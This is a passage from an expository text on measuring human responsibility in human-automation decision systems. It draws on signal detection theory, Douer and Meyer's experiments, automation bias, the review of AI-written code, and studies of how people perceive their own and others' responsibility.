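Douer and Meyer state the pattern as two propositions about a human and a module with the same payoffs. The first is that the human share always falls as the module's sensitivity rises, and always rises with the human's own. It rises with the human's sensitivity because the module fixes the two criteria, and the cutoffs are the logarithms of those criteria, divided by the human's d'. As the human's d' increases, both cutoffs move toward zero and the light affects the decision less. If the inspector's d' rises from 1 to 2.3, the distance between the cutoffs with the better module shrinks from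 3.9 to 1.7, and the human share rises from 12 to 47 per cent.

A more sensitive module brings the probability of a defect closer to 1 after red and closer to 0 after green. The cutoffs move so far apart that the human hardly ever overrules the light. The uncertainty about the action that remains once the light is known shrinks towards zero, while the total uncertainty about the action approaches the uncertainty about whether an item is good or defective. The ratio of remaining to total uncertainty therefore goes to zero.

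The second proposition concerns R, the module's sensitivity divided by the human's. The human's share tends to 0 as R grows without limit and to 1 as R approaches 0. Douer and Meyer's proof starts from the fact that the pair's best achievable sensitivity is at least that of its better member and at most the square root of the sum of the two squared sensitivities. As one member becomes far better than the other, these bounds converge, and a rational human will follow the better detector, whether that is the module or the human's own judgement.

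The first half of that proposition is sound, but the second needs a qualification. Douer and Meyer infer that a human who ignores the module makes choices statistically independent of it. But, like those of the weapon operator who had no screen, an inspector's choices can match a module's output without the inspector consulting it, because both depend on the truth. For an inspector who never makes a mistake, R is zero, yet the human share is only 55 per cent with the module that has a d' of 2.3 and 89 per cent with the weaker one. The share approaches 100 per cent only if the module's sensitivity approaches zero.

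The qualification makes little difference to the numbers that Douer and Meyer report, because they consider sensitivities only between 0.6 and 3. Within that range, a module with less than a third of the human's sensitivity is always a poor one. Their numbers come from the weapon example, with targets making up 20 per cent of objects and a criterion of 2.7:

| R (module's d' ÷ human's d') | Human share |
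|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Close to 1 |
| 1, both poor | 60–80% |
| 1, both skilled | 40–60% |
| Above 2 | Below 20% |
| Above 3 | Close to 0 |

Douer and Meyer report that their conclusions hold for other target frequencies and payoffs, as long as the human and the module's designers agree on them. A designer who knows R roughly can therefore estimate the human's share to within a limited range, without knowing either sensitivity exactly.

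The ratio of the human's skill to the module's determines the human's share least when the two are equally good. The share is then lower in skilled pairs than in poor ones. Douer and Meyer's explanation is that a poor module has little to offer, so the human relies on his or her own poor judgement, while a skilled human has good reason to give a skilled module equal weight. Part of the difference also arises without any deference, because two competent judges often reach the same answer. An inspector with a d' of 2.3 who never looked at the light of an equally good module would have a share of 77 per cent, because both would react to the same defects. The figure would be 99 per cent for a pair with a d' of 1.

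### Different aims

So far the inspector and the module's designers have agreed on what each mistake costs. If they disagree about that, or about how common defects are, the module will use a criterion that does not suit the inspector. Douer and Meyer found that this can raise the human share considerably, even when the module is far better at telling the two kinds apart. At an R of 3, the share is below 10 per cent when the criteria are similar and rises to between 40 and 50 per cent when one is more than ten times the other. At an R of 1/3, the share is very high whatever the criteria, because the module is of little use to the human. When the module is only one and a half times as good as the human and neither is very good, the criteria matter even more than at an R of 3.

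In the inspector's case, Douer and Meyer keep the module's d' at 2.3 but lower its criterion from 1 to 0.03. Designers would choose that setting if they thought a mistake about a defective item mattered fifty times as much as a mistake about a good one. The module now shows red for 99.6 per cent of the defective items, but also for 65 per cent of the good ones. A green light is 99 per cent reliable, and the inspector practically never overrules it. But nearly four items in five get a red light, and only 51 per cent of those are defective, so for most items the inspector has to decide by length. The inspector's predicted share of responsibility rises from 12 to 73 per cent.

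The cutoffs are further apart in this case (5.0) than in the module with matching aims (3.9), yet the human share is six times as large. The distance between the cutoffs is therefore a poor guide to influence if one light comes on much more often than the other. The entropy calculation allows for this by weighting each light by how often it comes on.

Making the module more cautious than the inspector can also let more defects through. Out of 400 defective items, the cautious module fails to flag only one or two. But the inspector, who follows the factory's payoffs and knows that half the red lights are false, accepts about 70 of the defective items it flagged. The system therefore misses about 71 defects, compared with 49 when the module uses the inspector's own criterion. Designers who put avoiding missed defects above almost everything else would have to persuade the inspector to share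 that priority, or remove the inspector's power to overrule a red light.

### What the predictions assume

The figures of 69 and 12 per cent apply to a rational inspector who knows exactly how good the module is. An inspector who misjudges the module will put the cutoffs in the wrong places. If the inspector mistakes the better module for the weaker one and sets the cutoffs 1.6 apart instead of 3.9, the inspector's share rises from 12 per cent to 57. Correct decisions fall from 87.8 per cent to 83.9, which is worse than the module would do alone. The opposite mistake lowers the share from 69 per cent to 18 and correct decisions from 74 per cent to 71. Participants in Douer and Meyer's experiments leaned towards the first mistake when the module was much better than they were.

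Meyer and Kuchar show the same effect across a range of trust levels. If the human trusts the aid too little, the pair performs like the human alone, and if the human trusts it too much, the pair performs like the aid alone. When the two differ widely in sensitivity, the pair outperforms its better member only within a narrow range of trust, and a small misjudgement is enough to lose the benefit. Misjudging trust is much less harmful when the two are equally sensitive, because relying on either one alone reduces performance only slightly.

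The predictions also assume that the human's information and the module's are *uncorrelated* once the true state is fixed, so they do not tend to make the same mistakes. This might hold for an inspector who measures length while the module measures weight, but it does not hold for one who looks at a blurred picture from the module's own camera. If the inspector and the module share aims, the module's light already gives the best decision that its reading allows, and a blurred copy of that reading cannot improve on it. A rational inspector would then follow every light and have a share of zero, however good the picture looked. Meyer and Kuchar expect correlated information to be common in practice, so they think their estimates of the benefit from pairing a person with an aid are probably too high.

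Another assumption is that the human faces the same penalty for a mistake whatever the module indicated. This may not hold in many workplaces. If managers forgive an inspector who followed a wrong light but punish one who wrongly overruled a right one, the inspector has a reason to move the cutoffs further apart than the factory's losses justify, and the human share falls. A further assumption is that the human's sensitivity is the same after either light. Meyer and Kuchar cite an earlier experiment in which people seemed to work at a different sensitivity when an alert was present, perhaps because they looked more carefully. An inspector who did this would find more of the false red lights than the model predicts.

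The bell curves matter less, and Douer and Meyer note that the approach works with other distributions. With bell curves, though, some reading is always extreme enough to justify overruling the module, so the human's share can come very close to zero but never reach it. Douer and colleagues could find a share of exactly zero in the cheese factory because the operators' evidence has no such extremes. An operator's recollection that a tank is full is only nine times as likely when the tank is full as when it is empty, and it would have to be roughly 600 times as likely to make checking worthwhile.

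### Why a higher share is not always better

The inspector has the final word but a 12 per cent share of the responsibility, and several changes can raise that share. The table starts from the inspector with a d' of 1 and the well-matched module with a d' of 2.3, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Human share | Correct decisions | Points per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 87.8% | 707 |
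| The inspector's d' rises to 2.3 | 47% | 93.2% | 838 |
| The inspector underrates the module | 57% | 83.9% | 613 |
| The module's d' falls to 1 | 69% | 74.2% | 382 |
| The module's criterion falls to 0.03 | 73% | 74.5% | 419 |

A rule requiring a human share of at least 50 per cent would reject the first two systems and approve the three that make more mistakes, so a factory could comply by buying a worse module. A system with a high human share can also perform well. An inspector with a d' of 2.3 and a module with a d' of 1 are right 89 per cent of the time, about as often as the opposite pairing, although the human share is 87 per cent in the first pairing and 12 per cent in the second.

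The share is better at showing where the work comes from. In the two systems with the highest shares, the inspector adds 122 and about 199 points per 1,000 items to what the module would have scored alone, against 7 in the original system. These inspectors matter more because they make up for a module that is weak or badly set. A designer deciding whether a person is worth having in the system would learn more from this difference in points than from the share alone. Even then, Meyer and Kuchar caution that detection is not the only benefit to consider, since an aid that adds nothing to accuracy may still reduce a person's workload or help them keep track of what is happening.

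Douer and Meyer describe a trade-off in which designers, as modules improve, can either let the human contribution shrink or preserve it by giving up some of the performance the module could deliver. They recommend neither course and leave the decision to regulators and designers, case by case. They are more critical of the compromise of keeping a human beside an ever better module only to satisfy a rule. The trade-off holds for an inspector whose abilities are fixed, but the second row of the table shows a way to avoid it. An inspector with better evidence of his or her own has four times the share and also makes the system more accurate. This requires the factory to supply evidence that the module does not already use, and the inspector to have the time and authority to act on it.

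## How missing information, time and authority limit human influence

Even a skilled inspector has little influence on a factory's decisions if all the evidence comes from the module, if items arrive faster than anyone can examine them, or if overruling the light is too risky. An inspector who has the evidence, the time and the authority may still follow the light more often than the evidence justifies. Each of these problems lowers the human's share of responsibility, and each needs a different design change.

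### Information

David Woods's 1985 paper *Cognitive Technologies* described a hypothetical expert program that determines what data it needs, gets them from the user and offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. The user formally has the final decision. Woods argued that the user in fact has two jobs, gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers, and that researchers knew very little about how well people can do the filtering. He quoted a complaint about circuit-design software that does nearly the whole layout but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to finish the job does not know why the program placed anything where it did, and must rethink the problem from the beginning.

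In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a monitoring task in industrial plants that she called impossible. A company installs a computer because it can consider more variables than an operator can, faster and by more exact criteria. For the same reasons, the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging them.

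Opaque models limit human influence further. With machine learning, Douer and Meyer note, even the developers may be unable to predict everything the system will do, so an operator with full authority to intervene may not know when to do so. The evidence on whether explanations help is discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it summarises, explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though some explanations contained errors. An explanation from the model gives a clinician no new evidence about the patient, and it helps only if she can compare it with something else, such as her own reading of the scan.

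Baum and Laux test a person's independence by asking whether they could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. A surgeon who can see tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. Independence can also diminish as a person uses a system. They describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and whose sense of danger, after long experience with it, has come to match the system's models. She can still examine the patient, but she is likely to miss the same cases as the system.

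Woods wanted designers to treat the machine's output as one piece of evidence among several, and to build tools that help people find and combine the relevant data. The weapon operator who sees only a screen of labels would benefit from a source that the module does not use, such as a separate camera. The module's own sensor readings would help less, because a faulty sensor would corrupt both the labels and the readings used to check them.

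### Attention and skill

Many companies keep operators to watch an automated process and take over when it fails. Bainbridge doubted that people can do either part of this job well. Vigilance studies from around 1950 had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic alarms can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

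Taking over is harder still. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may handle the process like a beginner. Operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly step in lacks that understanding, and has to act when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

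Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast the process can fail. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. Engineers should not build the plant if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. For slower failures, operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Since operators get less practice as failures become rarer, she suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training.

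*Ironies of Automation* is an essay based on other researchers' studies, mostly of process plants and flight decks, and it does not measure how much influence operators lose. The human share would not show this loss either, because a monitor who intervenes once a year has a share close to zero whether or not he or she can still handle a failure. A company therefore has to test whether the monitor can take over.

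### Review that cannot keep pace with output

Software developers who review AI-written code have too much to look at, which is the opposite of the problem Bainbridge's operators have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which another developer normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90 per cent of them were labelled as AI-written. The number of reviewers had grown only by a factor of 1.5, so each had about twice as much to review.

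| Share of pull requests with | Starting level | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The reviewers were doing at least as much work as before. If the shares and the volume start from the same baseline, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, and the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, and approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

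He and colleagues did not measure how well reviewers understood the code, and a reviewer who reads a change carefully may have no comments on it. Their figures also cannot establish the human share of responsibility. The proportion of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, but this does not show how often a reviewer's judgement stopped the rest.

They also looked for damage and found little. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the work, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They caution that these short-term signs miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and that the findings come from one company with unlimited AI budgets.

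The evidence that reviewers are inattentive is mixed. After He and colleagues' company set its target, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five coding agents with human developers and found that pull requests from four of the agents drew more comments on average, although all five agents' changes were merged faster than human ones. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human review comments per line of code had fallen in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. Both patterns can hold if changes are getting longer, and at He and colleagues' company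 the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

Adding more automated review is the easiest response, but it may not relieve human reviewers. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up, although developers thought it helped with quality and speed. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go in without a human reviewer, which at least directs limited attention to the code that needs it most.

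Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter check, in which independent auditors would choose an important piece of AI research or development and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they could not, work on it would stop until they had fixed the failure. The audits would test whether anyone understands the work well enough to influence it. They would not restore human influence over every change, because they would cover only a sample of the work. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that requires such a check.

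### Responsibility without authority

Understanding a process is of little use to someone who cannot change it. Woods warned of a *responsibility-authority double bind*, in which a person must answer for the outcome but can only accept or reject the machine's solution as a whole. If the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious, the person may never override the machine. Others may reject every solution, finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable. By contrast, people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both the authority and the responsibility.

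Penalties can create a double bind even when overrides are allowed, as the factory inspector's case shows. With the weaker module, which has a d' of 1, a rational inspector of equal ability has a share of 69 per cent. Suppose that managers leave the job description unchanged and still let the inspector overrule any light, but now deduct three extra points whenever the inspector overrules one that turns out to be right, and nothing extra for following a wrong one. The formula for the best criterion then gives cutoffs of −1.5 and +1.7 instead of −0.8 and +0.8. The inspector overrules the light about 55 times in 1,000 items instead of 183, and the human share falls to 30 per cent. Not counting the new penalties, the inspector adds about 70 points per 1,000 items to what the module would score alone, compared with 122 before.

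Evidence from real workplaces is thinner. Woods cited observations of the double bind with earlier decision aids and in automated process control, but gave no figures for how much influence the operators had lost. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She linked the operators' behavior to the value people place on their own skills, so the example is only weak evidence of a double bind.

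The obvious remedy is to give people powers that match what they must answer for. An operator could be allowed to pause the process, ask for more data or change part of a proposed solution. Managers could judge an operator who wrongly overrides the system by the same standard as one who wrongly agrees with it. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate ability, authority, responsibility and control in a single model. A designer could use such a model to check whether people have the power to carry out each of their duties.

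### Justified reliance and automation bias

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it, gets worse when people lack time. According to a summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias in 2010 to how people divide their attention, and people are especially likely to skip checks when their mental load is high.

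A person can follow a wrong recommendation without being biased. The factory's better module, with a d' of 2.3, shows the wrong light for about 125 items in 1,000. A perfectly rational inspector with a d' of 1 corrects about nine of these mistakes and goes along with the other 116, because the inspector's own evidence about length is too weak to justify more overrides. A researcher who counted only how often this inspector followed a wrong light would get 93 per cent and might diagnose a severe bias, even though the inspector was making the best possible use of the evidence.

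The human share falls both when someone sensibly relies on a better machine and when someone stops thinking, so the share alone does not show which has happened. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know what evidence the person could have consulted, how much time or effort that would have taken, and whether it would have improved the decision. A weapon operator who has a camera but never looks at it is deferring to the machine without justification, while one who is given only labels has no alternative.

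Clinical trials have found both useful reliance on AI and harmful deference to it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI model's predictions. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3 per cent. Accuracy fell with AI assistance in 32 observations, and 12 of these, equal to a tenth of the model's errors, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Accuracy improved more often than it fell. Considerable reliance is justified when advice is right almost 98 per cent of the time, but the trial does not show how the same pathologists would perform with a less accurate model.

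Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks and took longer, but again had no automatic advantage over the model alone. If a doctor and an AI together do no better than the AI alone, the doctor's corrections may be cancelled out by cases where the doctor overruled the AI when it was right.

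Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not make them check an AI system's recommendations more thoroughly. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked participants to select job applicants using an AI dashboard. One group received general information about the system, another a warning that it could make errors, and a third a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who received the warning checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who received the reminder did not. More thorough checking was correlated with better choices of applicants.

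Earlier experiments on accountability had more encouraging results. Bodkin and colleagues cite one from 1996 in which people who saw themselves as accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. A line in the instructions may be too weak to make people feel accountable. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which people relied less on a system after seeing it fail in training. Such training seems more promising than a reminder.

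### Gates and switches

These problems are likely to stay hidden when a person's involvement is what Baum and Laux call *corrective* rather than *constitutive*. They compare a person in the loop, who has constitutive involvement, to a gate, and a person on the loop, who has corrective involvement, to a switch. When the person at the gate is overloaded, either a queue forms, which a manager can see, or approvals become hasty. When the person at the switch is overloaded or inattentive, the outputs continue as usual and nothing looks wrong.

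Late in He and colleagues' study, the company began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many of them. Some reviewers whose approval had been required could now, at most, correct the code. Baum and Laux have different terms for these two arrangements, though a company could describe both as having a "human in the loop".

Their taxonomy also divides corrective involvement by timing. *Synchronous* correction happens before an output takes effect, as when an operator stops a shot. *Asynchronous* correction comes afterwards and can change only what the system does next, as when a manager reads the week's logs and adjusts the system's settings. In *anticipatory* correction, a person sets limits in advance and revises them based on experience. The term "on the loop" covers all three, but only synchronous correction can make the person a necessary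 cause of a particular output.

One person often has to both run a process and oversee it. Baum and Laux think this weakens the critical distance that oversight needs. They suggest having someone else review the overall pattern of decisions, and designing the system to flag when the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

Anticipatory involvement, such as choosing a system's settings before it runs, can have a large effect that Douer and Meyer's measure does not credit to any person. The factory's designers made the system miss more defects by lowering the better module's criterion, although they never handled an item. But the setting stays the same while the system runs, so it adds no uncertainty about what the system will do, and the formula counts its effects as part of the machine's contribution. The measure can therefore give the people who choose the settings a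 zero share of responsibility even when their choices change thousands of decisions.

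## What people contribute and what they are thought to contribute

The factory inspector's shares of 69 and 12 per cent are predictions for a perfectly rational person. A real inspector may overrule the light too often or too seldom, and the inspector and the manager may both misjudge how much the inspector contributes. Douer and Meyer therefore distinguish three quantities. *Theoretical responsibility* is the human share their model predicts for the rational person. *Measured responsibility* is the same ratio of entropies, calculated from what someone actually chose. *Subjective responsibility* is how much people believe the human contributed, as rated from 1 to 7 on questionnaires. A rating of 4 does not correspond to any particular share.

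### Students in the inspector's place

The inspector's task comes from a laboratory at Tel Aviv University. Sixty students, most of them in engineering, looked at rectangles that stood in for factory items and accepted or rejected each one by its height. A small square on the screen showed the module's classification in red or green. Douer and Meyer varied how far the heights of good and defective items overlapped, so that half the students had a d' of 1 on their own and the other half had a d' of 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak module (d' of 1) and a strong one (d' of 2.3). Half the students at each d' level started with the strong module, which made four groups of 15. After each item, the students saw whether they had been right and how many points they had won or lost.

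| Student's d' | Module's d' | Predicted share | Measured share | Best distance between cutoffs | Students' average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.1 |

As the model predicts, the human share fell when the module was better and rose when the student was better, and the module made much more difference. The prediction was badly wrong only for the less able students with the strong module, whose share was almost four times what the model predicted.

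These students relied too little on the light. Their two cutoffs were only about half as far apart as they should have been. In the model, an inspector with a d' of 1 and cutoffs 2.0 apart would have a share of 47 per cent, so the narrow gap explains nearly all of the excess. This inspector would overrule the light about 97 times in 1,000 items, whereas a rational inspector would do so 16 times. About 39 of the 97 would be right and 58 wrong, so the system would be correct 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for the module alone. The students' results fit this pattern. Their combined sensitivity with the strong module was 2.0, and they could have had 2.3 by ignoring the rectangles and obeying every light.

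Douer and Meyer's explanation is that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the module's. The design may have encouraged this, since the students always had a light and never found out how well they would do without one.

A second experiment tested the effect of different aims. Thirty new students with a d' of 1 worked with the strong module and with its cautious version, which has the same d' but a criterion of 0.03. Their measured share was 43 per cent with the strong module, against a predicted 12, and 85 per cent with the cautious version, against a predicted 73. As predicted, they took on a much larger share when the aims differed.

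The students handled the cautious module's red lights almost perfectly, but they distrusted its green lights, which were 99 per cent reliable. The best cutoff after a green light was 4.6, and their average was 0.6. With that cutoff, an inspector would throw away about 29 good items in every 1,000 to catch, on average, less than one defective one. The students' combined sensitivity with this module was 1.0, no better than their sensitivity without it.

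Douer and Meyer (2022) repeated part of the first experiment with 30 pairs of students in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. One student in each pair, the actor, did the task with a d' of 1 while the other sat behind and watched. The actors' measured share was 81 per cent with the weak module, against a predicted 69, and 49 per cent with the strong one, against a predicted 12. Their cutoffs were again too close together. Across the three experiments, students with a d' of 1 had shares of 46, 43 and 49 per cent with the strong module when the best share was 12, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

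Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and average measured shares for the six combinations of student and module in the first two experiments. The six points therefore lie close to a straight line, but this does not make the predicted and measured shares equal. The best-fitting line puts the measured share at about 37 per cent plus 0.58 times the predicted share, so a prediction of 69 per cent goes with a measured share of about 77 per cent, and a prediction of 12 per cent with about 44 per cent. The model ranks the six situations well, but a designer using it to forecast behaviour would have to correct the low predictions upwards. The size of the correction is uncertain because the line is based on six averages from 90 students doing one task.

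### Whether a pair beats its better member

The less able students would have scored higher by obeying the strong module, and experiments with modern AI systems show a similar pattern on average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers in which people worked with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone.

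The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, with differences of 0.64 and −0.23, in an almost entirely separate set of studies that mostly used older kinds of AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a decision task from that earlier analysis in which people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Someone who compared the joint result only with that of people alone would conclude that the partnership was a success.

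According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found that human-AI pairs usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but better than either alone when the person was. It also found losses in decision tasks, gains in content-creation tasks, and no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. In signal detection theory, a rational person who judges the AI accurately never does worse with it than the better of the two would alone, so the losses in decision tasks suggest that people rely on the AI at the wrong times.

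The average of −0.35 is a poor guide to any one workplace, because results vary greatly between studies. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because it uses the score of whichever did better, the person or the AI, and the higher of two noisy scores is partly luck. This matters most when the two are about equally good. The average is also uncertain because AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the figures. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

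They also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different sub-tasks. For function allocation, this suggests giving people work that the machine does not do, instead of asking them to judge cases the machine has already judged. The finding is exploratory, though, and the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

None of these figures measures the human share, and a high share can accompany a loss of this kind. In the model, most of the extra overrides that raised the less able students' share to 46 per cent were mistakes.

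### From rectangles to professionals

Using rectangles lets the experimenter set how well the person and the module each tell the cases apart, and ensure that their errors are independent. Nobody knows these quantities for a radiologist and a scanner's software, or can change one while holding the other fixed. The student experiments are therefore good evidence that the human share depends on relative skill and on differences in aims. They also show that people can rely far too little on a better module even when the task is simple, they get feedback on every item and they have a small cash incentive.

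The laboratory results with students cannot show how large a professional's share is, or even whether it is above or below the rational share. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of items were defective and the strong module was wrong about one item in eight, so a student would have seen about six of its mistakes in the 50 practice items. At the Israeli cheese factory, only about one empty-tank alert in 3,900 is false. An operator there can go for weeks without seeing a mistake and may come to trust the system too much. This automation bias, which is common in some workplaces, would lower the operator's share, whereas the students trusted the module too little, which raised theirs.

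Professionals also have evidence that a student with one rectangle lacks. A doctor can order another test or ask a colleague, and a control-room operator may remember what happened an hour ago. But professionals get tired, and they may never learn whether a decision was right. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their task was abstract, their feedback immediate and their participants Israeli students, and they call for studies in real settings. The choice of participants does seem to matter, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

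To find out whether a professional's share was too high or too low, a researcher would need a complete log, the true state of each case, and some cases that the professional judged without the machine. The student experiments had all of this except the unaided cases.

### How people judge their own part

After working with each module, the students in the first two experiments rated how much they had used the light, whether they had relied on it more than on their own judgement, and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer averaged the three answers so that a higher number meant a larger perceived human contribution. The more able students averaged 4.9 with the weak module and 3.9 with the strong one, while the less able students averaged 4.3 and 2.5. Across the six combinations of student and module, the ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares.

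Douer and Meyer's data support the claim that people know in which situations they contribute more, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that people judge their own contribution quite accurately. The researchers put people's ratings and their shares on a common scale to compare them. This shows whether the two rise and fall together, but not whether people believe their share is 20 per cent or 50.

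The students also seem to have based their ratings more on the module's apparent quality than on what they had done. In the first experiment, the measured share statistically explained only about a third of the effect that the combination of student and module had on the ratings. When Douer and Meyer added the students' opinions of the module's ability and of their own to the analysis, the opinion of the module explained the most. This kind of analysis cannot prove what caused the ratings, particularly because the opinions and the ratings came from the same questionnaire.

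In the second experiment, the students rated the cautious module's ability to tell good items from defective ones at 3.6, compared with 5.9 for the other module, although both had a d' of 2.3. Their mistake was understandable, because the cautious module's lights matched the item's true state only 61 per cent of the time, and students who saw many false red lights could not easily tell whether the module detected defects poorly or had a low criterion for showing a red light. In that experiment, people could judge their own contribution by how good the module seemed, because the module that seemed worse was also the one to overrule more often. The same method would mislead someone who thought highly of a module but kept overruling it.

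Restricting people's options may have little effect on how responsible they feel until no choice is left. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble on each of ten flights. The screen showed six actions, and a simulated AI greyed out some of the unsafe ones, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for it.

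Overseers with a single option felt much less responsible than the rest, but those with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Faas and colleagues did not calculate causal shares, which would probably follow a different pattern. If a person chose evenly among the options the AI left, and all six actions were equally common overall, the human share would be 100 per cent with six options, 77 with four, 39 with two and 0 with one. On these simple assumptions, the AI could take over more than half of the choice without the overseer feeling significantly less responsible.

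The result has another possible explanation. Participants with only one option made better decisions on the first nine flights, because the AI had left them the right one. Those with more options made more mistakes, so they had probably crashed drones they could have saved. When they said they were responsible for "the crash", some may have been thinking of those earlier flights. The participants were also novices, and no real drone was at stake.

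Being able to refuse did little to preserve participants' feeling of responsibility. Participants offered only one action could still reject it, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejecting was a "pseudo-choice" because it could not resolve the emergency. They warn that designers could exploit their findings by adding useless options to make overseers feel responsible. They think it would be unreasonable to hold an overseer morally responsible when the only formal choice is between one suitable action and one unsuitable one.

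### How others judge it

In the first student experiment, Douer and Meyer also asked whether a human aided by the module "remains responsible for the classification process". The average ratings were 5.9 with the weak module and between 4.3 and 5.0 with the strong one, all higher than the corresponding ratings of the students' own contribution. After rescaling both sets of answers, Douer and Meyer concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. But rescaling can remove the overall difference that would show a bias against others, and the two questions differed. A student could think that the module contributed most to the classification and that the person whose job it was remained responsible.

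The study with 30 pairs is a better test, because actors and observers answered the same questions about the same person. The actors' ratings of the human contribution fell from 4.5 with the weak module to 2.5 with the strong one, while the observers' fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. At the end, Douer and Meyer asked which module the actor had relied on more. On a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant "by far" the better module, the actors' average was 6.2 and the observers' was 5.0.

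Observers therefore adjusted their ratings too little for the quality of the module. With the weak module, they rated the human's contribution slightly lower than the actors did, so they were not simply holding the human more responsible in every case. If we treat the scale as running evenly from no contribution to full contribution, the actors' ratings fell by a third of the scale and the observers' by less than a fifth, while the measured share fell by 32 percentage points. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that the actors tracked the change better.

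Douer and Meyer relate this to the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character or ability and neglect their circumstances. A simpler explanation might be that observers had less information than actors. When the light was red and the actor rejected a tall rectangle, the actor had at least some idea whether they had obeyed the light or judged the height, but an observer could not tell.

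Observers do take the machine's role into account when someone describes it to them. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults one of three versions of a story about a legal decision that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only searched and organised documents. In another, it made a recommendation that the human reviewer could examine and reject. In the third, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

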